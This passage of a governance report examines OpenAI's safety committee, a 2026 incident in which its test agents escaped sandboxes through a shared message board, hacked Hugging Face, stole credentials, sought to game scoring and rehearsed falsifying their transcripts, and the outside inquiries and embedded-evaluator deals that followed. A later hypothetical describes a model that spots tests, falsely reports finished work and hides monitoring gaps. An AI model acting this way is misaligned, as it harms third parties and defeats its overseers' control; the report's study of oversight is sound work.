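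Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, and the committee can ask them for information. But they work for the executives whose decisions the committee reviews, and relying on such staff had already served one director badly in Labenz's case. The agreements require the company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, so the committee could ask for analysts who report only to the committee. OpenAI has not disclosed what it provides.

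The overlap between the two boards is another concern. Before Christiano joined, the Foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they shared responsibility for the success of the company they oversaw. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten as having business ties to OpenAI or its market. One of them, D'Angelo, is on the SSC, and his company, Quora, runs the chatbot platform Poe, a major OpenAI customer. A delayed model could hurt Quora's business, though this doesn't show that he has ever put Quora's interests first. Directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, a rule meant for such cases, but outsiders cannot see whether they follow it.

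Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode who co-wrote this criticism, had been more hopeful in 2025, when he told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, especially if it could hire staff. He also said the commitments might turn out to be "words on paper". The delays are some evidence against that, but ten months after he spoke, the committee had not visibly hired staff.

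Christiano's appointment is the clearest change since the group published its criticism. He describes his seat as being on the nonprofit board. The agreements required that by late October 2026 the nonprofit have a second director who does not also serve on the company's board. If Christiano stays off that board, he fills this gap, which the group had pointed out. He brings the committee expertise and perhaps more independence, but his appointment does not give it a staff. Some embedded assessors now have a right to approach the committee directly, which gives it a source of information outside the company but also more material to review.

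## The inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI invited METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate how the agents had behaved, and announced that the SSC was overseeing the company's own review. METR and the committee were dealing with the same events in the same weeks, but there is no public sign that they spoke.

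### The break-in

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and did not intend the agents to reach the internet or one another.

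Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They used a service that supplied software to their sandboxes as a shared message board, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and used them to get in. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, stole more credentials and copied four private collections of code.

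### Who knew, and when

OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of what its staff noticed before and after the attack. Most of the dates below come from its technical report, released on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet | An internal team sees an agent doing both |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the message board, but advise that the test need not stop |
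| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the software service. OpenAI repairs it and restarts its cyber tests | Security staff learn that agents had taken administrator control. The leaders handling the outage do not know about the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts it off. OpenAI does not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | The public knows of the attack, but not whose agents carried it out |
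| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert | Security staff see unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials | Both realise that they are probably investigating the same agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' part | The public, and the SSC, which OpenAI says it is briefing |

OpenAI (2026) announced its part on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Not For Private Gain stresses that a week passed before OpenAI realised its models were responsible, and that it did so only after Hugging Face had gone public. Both descriptions are fair but incomplete. The alert of 19 July was OpenAI's own, and its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Those credentials would probably have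 led them to Hugging Face anyway. But Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its records. This work let OpenAI make the connection within a day.

The earlier warnings are more troubling. Responders investigating the 27 June alert identified the message board, but eight days later the leaders handling the outage did not know it existed. They closed one of the routes the agents had used and wiped the board without realising what it was. Agents had built a new board by 8 July. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

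Not For Private Gain, writing in September, could not find out whether anyone had told the SSC about the signs in May and June, and asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the committee informed. The sequence of events suggests that the committee probably did not understand the danger before the attack. The committee relies on company leaders for briefings, and the leaders closest to the problem had not heard of the message board. But the team that noticed the message board in May may have told somebody else, and the SSC may have heard about the July outage as an ordinary security problem.

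OpenAI has conceded that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. In August it promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June responders might well have stopped the test under that rule. But OpenAI's summary of the changes does not cover when the SSC must hear of an incident, or what an outside evaluator should do with a warning.

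### What OpenAI asked the outsiders to do

OpenAI brought in outsiders for two jobs. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, checked OpenAI's understanding of what the agents had done in the affected networks. OpenAI lists CrowdStrike among the experts it retained to assist its outside lawyers. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined the agents' behaviour and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

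The second team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent a total of six days at its offices, ending on 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and valued that use at about $400,000.

The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how far they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. METR could not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen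 in training, or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

These limits kept the inquiry from examining escalation. The May sighting came before the agreed dates. The 27 June alert fell within them, but the seven questions were about the agents, so METR had no mandate to ask why the responders let the test continue or whom they told. Everything the public knows about the handling of the early warnings therefore comes from OpenAI.

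### What they saw and concluded

METR could not search OpenAI's records directly and relied on OpenAI's staff to supply the data it asked for. The team had planned a single two-day visit and at first had about 285 transcripts, which are records of everything an agent did and wrote while reasoning. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice, raised the total to about 1,300 transcripts and supplied the contents of the main message board. The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It was never able to question the research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible to its own researchers too.

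The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had worked out the secret codes for their tasks within hours, but did not simply submit them because they wrongly inferred that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many recognised that this went beyond their assigned task and did it anyway. They also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small, successful trials of this.

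METR acknowledged weaknesses in its inquiry. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of words long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and its summaries were often too charitable to the agents. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR found no instance of the model lying to it, but was not confident that it would have caught one.

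Readers on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, discussed these limits in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One complained that the team was far too small and could not look into the most alarming events, such as the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Another thought that no other industry would call the report independent, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. Others replied that OpenAI had twice widened the team's access, and that a limited outside report was much better than the company's account alone.

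The return visits count in OpenAI's favour, since a company that wanted only the appearance of an inquiry could have stopped after two days. The complaint about scope is harder to answer. OpenAI may have had good reasons to start with narrow questions while its staff were still working out what had happened, but it could have commissioned a second inquiry into its handling of the warnings afterwards.

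### Where the findings went

METR gave OpenAI a private report before publishing anything. That report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of the wording, emphasis and structure in response. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the public report notes otherwise.

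METR also admits that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. A board committee would still have reason to want the private version, and to ask the investigators what they might have put more strongly.

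It is unclear whether the SSC did either. OpenAI said in July that its review had "oversight from" the committee, and that it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and how much they slowed research. On 28 July OpenAI added that it would go over the completed review with the SSC and the SAG. It did not explain what the oversight involved, and its August summary of the incident does not mention the committee. METR could not examine this because the agreement barred it from assessing how OpenAI ran its investigation.

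On this evidence, company staff told the SSC about the incident, and METR's findings could reach the committee only through the same staff. The committee may still have read the private report in full and questioned management closely about it. OpenAI could resolve the uncertainty by stating what the SSC received and whether its members met the investigators.

### The training pauses

After the attack, OpenAI ended the ExploitGym runs on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. In August it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company was also moving resources to safety work. OpenAI had to consider Astra's cyber capabilities as well as the incident. It restarted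 its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.

A month later OpenAI paused again. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past restrictions meant to confine it to a stored copy of the web, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second pause in three months. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it lasted until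 1 October.

Nobody is on record as having ordered either pause. OpenAI's statements use "we" throughout and name no executive or committee. The SSC might have requested one or both, but its chair's testimony about two delayed models can't settle this because it came in May, before these events. The committee's best-documented power is to stop releases, whereas leadership can pause training on its own.

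It is also unclear whether outside evaluators influenced the pauses. They could have influenced the one in August, since METR's team finished its third visit two days before TIME published Heath's article, and OpenAI had already seen two earlier versions of METR's report. But OpenAI attributes that pause to the incident and to Astra's abilities, and does not mention METR's findings. The clearest outside influence on OpenAI that summer came from Hugging Face, which was not acting as an evaluator and learned about the models' behaviour when it was attacked.

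### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, METR's technical contact, along with Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at about the time the September pause ended. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation. The Wall Street Journal broke the story. According to Sinkewicz's (2026) account of it, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the company accused all three of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

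An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October OpenAI added that they had broken clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called their conduct a breach of trust but gave no details.

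The three deny wrongdoing. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang had access to an executive's email account because she had once helped with recruitment. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access but it failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

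They set out this defence in their letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, on the grounds that all three bodies oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking information about new model designs to the press. They mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board, and said OpenAI had never put that accusation to them. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to honour Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

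In a statement on 9 October, after the letter, OpenAI disputed the researchers' version of events. None of the three bodies appears to have replied in public. The SSC may have taken the matter up privately, and directors do not usually debate a dismissal in public.

Much of the disagreement over Korbak is about what the rules were in August. OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information were clear. The three wrote that its rules for the inquiry were still unsettled, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. Both could be true if OpenAI had a clear general policy on confidential information but nobody had settled how it applied to an investigator the company had invited in. Korbak could then have broken a rule in good faith. OpenAI could also have evidence of something worse that it cannot publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. Without seeing the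 policy or the messages in question, an outsider has no sound basis for choosing between the two accounts.

### Depending on one employee

The dismissals came a month after METR published its report, so they cannot have affected it. But they show how much an outside inquiry can depend on a few people inside the company. METR needed someone to find the right data, explain how OpenAI had assembled it and connect the team with researchers who were busy with the incident. When the team found that its transcripts were incomplete, somebody at OpenAI had to make the case for sharing more. METR thanks the staff for being forthcoming but does not describe who did what, so Korbak's role is uncertain. A less helpful contact could have left the team with only 285 transcripts and a much weaker report.

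The contact matters even more when an evaluator has a warning to deliver. Suppose METR had found signs that the responders in June had been careless. That was outside its seven questions, so METR would naturally have mentioned it to its contact, who would then have had to decide whether to pass criticism of his colleagues to his superiors. An employee who has just seen a colleague dismissed after dealing with the same evaluator may wait for written permission, or leave out the part most likely to cause trouble. The warning could then arrive late or weakened even if no one set out to suppress it.

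The evaluator may hold back too, because a considerate investigator will ask fewer awkward questions if a frank conversation could get the contact fired. If the contact leaves, his successor has to learn the history of the inquiry before he can argue for any of its findings. These problems would exist even if OpenAI was justified in dismissing Korbak. In 2022 Nathan Labenz bypassed the staff who managed him and lost his access to GPT-4. METR worked through the contact it was given and kept its access, but the contact lost his job, and he says this was because of his conversations with METR.

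Companies have sensible reasons to route an evaluator through one person. It limits how many people handle secrets and saves staff from answering the same question repeatedly, which matters a lot during a security emergency. OpenAI could keep those advantages and still write down what a contact may share, appoint a deputy who knows the work, and let the evaluator send its private report to the SSC as well as to staff. As far as the public knows, METR's inquiry had none of these provisions.

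## Outside assessors working inside the companies

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices in the summer of 2026 and depended on staff to find the records they asked for. In September the heads of several AI companies promised outside evaluators much more access. Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same level of access as its employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomes these statements and cites posts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

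Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies. Until recently they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company might have been using the model internally for some time, and a model that worked against its developer could already have made an unauthorised copy of itself or tampered with the training of its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors every use of a model and how staff respond when something looks wrong. Apollo argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That is hard to dispute, since nearly all the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

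An assessor who examines a company's habits will sometimes find fault with its staff, perhaps including the people who arranged the visit. The assessor then needs to be able to report to someone above them, more than someone who only tests models does.

OpenAI's programme began in November 2026 with four agreements, which the company said fulfilled its commitments under a White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's pledge, which he considers much stronger. He suspects OpenAI is retreating from the pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead up to it. If he is right, OpenAI can meet the accord without giving anyone the access Altman described.

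### The four agreements

Apollo Research, one of four assessors with different jobs, is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that models do not show it in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

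METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the access the two organisations have agreed. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a separate METR assessment of its monitoring.

Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and will use its methods to monitor and debug training.

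Transluce and Apollo have described their own terms in some detail. Most of what is known about the other two comes from OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length.

| | Transluce | Apollo Research | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months | Two assessments planned, length unclear | Unclear |
| **Access** | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some staff | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Model internals |
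| **Payment** | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Publication** | Its own report, on released models only | Two reports | Unclear | Findings as the work progresses |
| **Redaction** | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | Unclear |
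| **Escalation** | Point of contact, then executives and the SSC, with a right to go to the SSC directly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The gaps do not mean that an assessor accepted worse terms. For example, METR took no payment for the Hugging Face inquiry and may well have declined payment again.

The known terms improve on those in the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, which gave the company approval over publication and mentioned no route to a board. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions. It can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. These rights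 don't force OpenAI to grant a request, but they make an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing.

### Transluce's route to the committee

Transluce has a written procedure for disagreements about "access, redactions, or other conditions". Its staff must first raise them with their point of contact at OpenAI. If a disagreement isn't settled there, it can go to OpenAI's executives and the SSC. If that is not enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

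The third and last step is the important one, and Transluce needs nobody's permission to take it. The second step also mentions the SSC, but since the third is "direct", the second presumably involves the company's staff passing the matter up or at least presenting their side. Transluce seems to decide whether the earlier steps were sufficient, because the right would be of little use if OpenAI could block it by declaring itself satisfied.

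Nathan Labenz had no such clause in 2022, and he lost his access after asking friends where to take his warning. Transluce can contact the committee without disclosing anything to outsiders.

The procedure still has weaknesses. Transluce's summary includes no deadlines, so a contact who takes another week over a complaint can use up a sixth of the pilot. Nor does it require the committee to reply or to meet the assessors, or guarantee that Transluce will keep its access after a complaint. However, OpenAI would find it much harder to remove an organisation that can publish its terms than a volunteer who had told almost nobody he was there.

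Money and future work may influence an assessor more than the threat of removal. Transluce takes no fee, which removes the most obvious pressure, but it and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. They have not settled the details, and an assessor that took a warning above its host's management while those details were open would still have to negotiate them with the same company. METR admitted that a similar concern affected some of its drafting decisions after the Hugging Face inquiry, and it has probably occurred to Transluce's staff too.

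### Do the other three have the same right?

Only Transluce's right to go directly to the SSC is firmly established. Apollo, METR and Goodfire probably have some procedure for disputes too, because OpenAI lists "oversight and dispute resolution" among its protocols for embedded assessments in general, alongside rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Their procedure may well be the same as Transluce's, since companies prefer standard terms and OpenAI would struggle to justify letting one assessor approach the committee while refusing another. But the general protocol could also let assessors take disputes only to executives, and Transluce could have negotiated its access to the committee separately.

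The answer matters most for Apollo and METR. Transluce is assessing the quality of OpenAI's tests, so it will typically find that a test misses something. Apollo is checking whether models have already tried to undermine the people who use them. If it finds that one has, the finding is a warning about a model in daily use. METR could find something similar about a training run, which could progress a long way while METR writes its report.

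Goodfire's position is different because its work, according to OpenAI, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an organisation whose findings go to the researchers who asked for help is less likely to need a board committee. If it did need one, it could probably use OpenAI's general complaints policy, whose wording about people who provide services to the company fits Goodfire better than the other three.

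### Does the clause cover a warning that a model is unsafe?

Read strictly, Transluce's procedure is for disputes about how it does its work. A judgement that a model is dangerous is not a disagreement about access or redactions, and calling it a disagreement about "other conditions" stretches the phrase. The clause's final sentence uses a wider word, "concerns", which would ordinarily include concerns about safety. But Transluce can use that step only if the earlier ones, which are about disputes, prove insufficient, so the narrow reading seems to fit the wording better. Transluce has published a summary of its terms, and the contract itself may be clearer.

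In practice the difference may be small. The directors on a safety committee are unlikely to send back a warning because the assessor used the wrong clause, and OpenAI would have little basis for calling it a leak, since the committee is entitled to see all of Transluce's findings. A worried assessor will also usually want more evidence. If OpenAI refuses to provide it, that is a disagreement about access, which the clause plainly covers, and Transluce would have to tell the committee why the evidence mattered.

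However, an assessor should not need to be inventive to deliver a warning. Under time pressure, a cautious lawyer at Transluce might advise waiting for the final report, and a less cooperative company could use the narrow reading to discipline an assessor who did not wait. Adding a sentence to the agreement that allows the assessor to notify the SSC of a serious risk at any time would remove the doubt.

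The terms do guarantee that the committee receives the complete, unredacted findings, including any safety judgement Transluce puts in them, whatever the escalation clause means. This is a clear improvement on the Hugging Face inquiry, after which the public could not tell whether the SSC had read METR's private report. But a right to raise concerns can be used during an assessment, while a report usually comes at the end.

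### A finding that only the committee would see

The terms most affect models that OpenAI uses internally and has not released. Transluce will have access to at least one of these models but may not publish results about it.

Suppose OpenAI's staff use an internal-only model to write the software that monitors the company's other models. The model scored well on the company's tests for deception. In the third week of the pilot, a Transluce researcher reads its raw chains of thought and finds that it often recognises the tests and behaves well for that reason. She rewrites some of the tests to look like ordinary work. On these, the model claims to have finished tasks it has not done, and in a few cases it leaves gaps in the monitoring software and hides them.

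She takes this to her point of contact. He thinks her rewritten tasks are unrealistic and the gaps are ordinary mistakes. She asks for transcripts of the model's everyday use, which would show who is right. He refuses, because those transcripts are full of details about unreleased products.

Because this dispute is about access, she can use the clause. She takes the dispute to an executive, who sides with the contact, and then to the SSC. The committee could ask for the transcripts itself, have someone it trusts read them, or require the company to restrict the model until the question is settled. The committee is best known for its power to halt a release, but no release is planned, so it would have to rely on its broader power to make the company reduce a risk.

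If she does not escalate, the committee should still learn of the finding when it receives Transluce's unredacted findings, but by then the model may have written much more monitoring software.

The public would learn very little in either case. Transluce could report that OpenAI had refused its request for certain transcripts, but could not publish what it had found in the internal model, so readers would not know how much the refusal mattered. Transluce might be able to publish its findings if OpenAI later released the model, but its summary leaves this unclear, saying only that its public information will come from assessments of released models.

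There are sensible reasons for keeping such results private. A description of how an unreleased model evades its monitors could help other people build a model that does the same, or reveal to competitors what OpenAI is working on. But the restriction removes the pressure that publication normally puts on a company. If the SSC read the finding and did nothing, Transluce could take its warning no further, and nobody outside the two organizations would know there had been anything to act on.

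The committee's part-time directors would also need time to understand the finding, and in 2027 they may receive reports from several assessors at once.

### What employees tell assessors

Assessors will learn some of the most useful things from conversation. A researcher may mention over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, or that a test was dropped because models kept failing it. This information may not be in any document the assessor thought to request.

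Apollo's agreement allows it to publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information, which is called an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. In the example of the monitor, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm the gap or look for it in the monitoring records. If neither step confirmed the gap, Apollo would report that it had asked for an attestation and had not received one.

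The rule has some merit. Employees misremember things, exaggerate and talk about projects they know only by rumour, and a company is entitled to object when a public report presents an offhand remark as fact. The rule may also protect the employee, since the published version will come from the company or from records rather than from her. But it works badly for facts that nobody wrote down. Records that show a monitor was off may not show that a manager knew and told everyone not to worry.

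As Apollo describes it, the rule covers publication, so it does not necessarily stop an assessor from passing an unconfirmed remark to the SSC, which could question the people involved and does not need an attestation. That would be a good use of a board committee, but it is unclear whether Apollo can approach the SSC at all.

A second restriction applies earlier, when an employee wants to talk to the assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo, and it must be involved before a conversation with anyone else becomes substantive. An employee without approval therefore could not discuss a complaint about her manager with Apollo without the company knowing. She has reason to worry about this, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October over their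 dealings with an outside organisation, in circumstances they dispute.

The list of approved employees may also make it easier for those on it to talk to Apollo, since they know that doing so is part of their job. This partly meets Korbak and colleagues' request for clear rules. Employees who are not on the list lose out, and a company cannot easily predict which of its employees will notice a problem.

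### How far the programme falls short of the pledge

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. This is better evidence than a critic's statement would be, because Transluce has read the agreement and has an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, where much of its discussion takes place. She asked what it would be like to be an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also find the conditions unacceptable. He himself thinks the company chose credible assessors for valuable work,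 and gives it credit for doing so voluntarily.

OpenAI defends the access it gives assessors partly by pointing to its depth. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors are getting some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet approved and can obtain official statements about things they have learned informally.

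Some of this is persuasive. Few companies would let strangers read all their internal messages in the first month of a pilot, and an assessor with a clear question may learn more from the right training records than from a year of chat messages. OpenAI was also concerned about security after a summer in which its own agents had broken out of their test environments. These are reasons to start small, but Altman had promised something larger and had not mentioned a gradual start. Korbak and colleagues feared in October that OpenAI would give outside auditors much more limited access after the dismissals. The programme is narrower than the pledge, but there is no evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

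Narrow access also limits escalation, because an assessor can warn the SSC only about what she has seen or heard. A right to approach directors is less useful if she must choose her questions before she knows where the problems are. The Hugging Face inquiry had this weakness, since its agreed dates left out the first sighting of the agents' message board. Access to Slack might have led an assessor to that sighting in May, or she might have missed it among irrelevant messages.

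### What outside proposals say about boards

The January 2026 auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues proposes that boards, and in some cases regulators, receive unredacted reports. Transluce's agreement follows this proposal quite closely on the SSC. That may not be a coincidence, because the paper's many contributors include people from Transluce, Apollo and METR, though not all of them necessarily endorse every proposal.

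The paper also recommends that auditors examine the company as a whole, including its governance records and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor with access to the committee's papers could check whether warnings that OpenAI staff received ever reached the directors, a question that has come up repeatedly. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use, so they are unlikely to answer it.

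Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four assurance levels by how much confidence the audits justify. At the first level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. The second requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet technically feasible. OpenAI's pilot seems to move towards the second level in the access it gives assessors, but not in the breadth of what they assess.

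*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research group GovAI, treats escalation as one of seven issues that any embedded assessment has to address, along with scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement and disclosure. It recommends that companies establish clear mechanisms for escalation and that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. By that standard Transluce's six weeks are too short. The interval before the planned follow-up also matters, because an assessor who has left the company's offices may no longer be able to see whether the company fixed the fault.

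Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer, as Apollo is now doing with its four claims about OpenAI. This approach would suit a board committee well. A director may not know how to interpret a model's score on a deception test, but she will understand at once if an assessor shows her that the company was wrong when it assured her that no model had attempted subversion during internal use.

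The first conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter are that assessors keep full editorial control, have no significant other business with the company and accept no reward that depends on their findings; that companies bring in several organisations with different expertise; and that assessors are open about their methods, access and terms. The letter also calls on evaluators to examine a company's oversight practices and any serious incident, in addition to its models. The Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions evaluators work under, and Transluce will use it to document its own conditions in its final report. Those conditions include an evaluator's route to the board. If every assessor documented that route in the same way, readers could compare OpenAI's treatment of its four assessors without piecing it together from separate announcements.

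Disclosure of this sort helps the public more than it helps the board. It would reveal that an assessor had no way to reach the directors, and might shame the company into providing one, but it would not get a warning to them in the meantime.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI, and Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response. Outside evaluators have already looked closely at some of Anthropic's work. In early November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's model development. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. Such a report can alarm the public and lawmakers even if no director has read it.

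Google DeepMind's position is less definite. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported embedded evaluators in September, but his support alone doesn't settle who they would be, what they would see or where they could take a complaint.

It is also unclear whether an assessor inside Anthropic could take a warning to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A promise of employee-level access covers what an assessor may see but does not settle whom she may warn. The trust is separate from the company, so an assessor working at Anthropic with full use of its systems might still have no way to reach the trustees. The trust has some powers over outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but those reviews are a different arrangement, in which an outside organisation reads and comments on the company's account of its risks.

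## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has promised embedded evaluators the same access as its employees. Its rules on who must hear about a serious risk are in a separate document, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The policy leaves most decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) usually hear about those decisions afterwards, but the trust can demand an outside review of the company's account of its risks.

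### Two people decide

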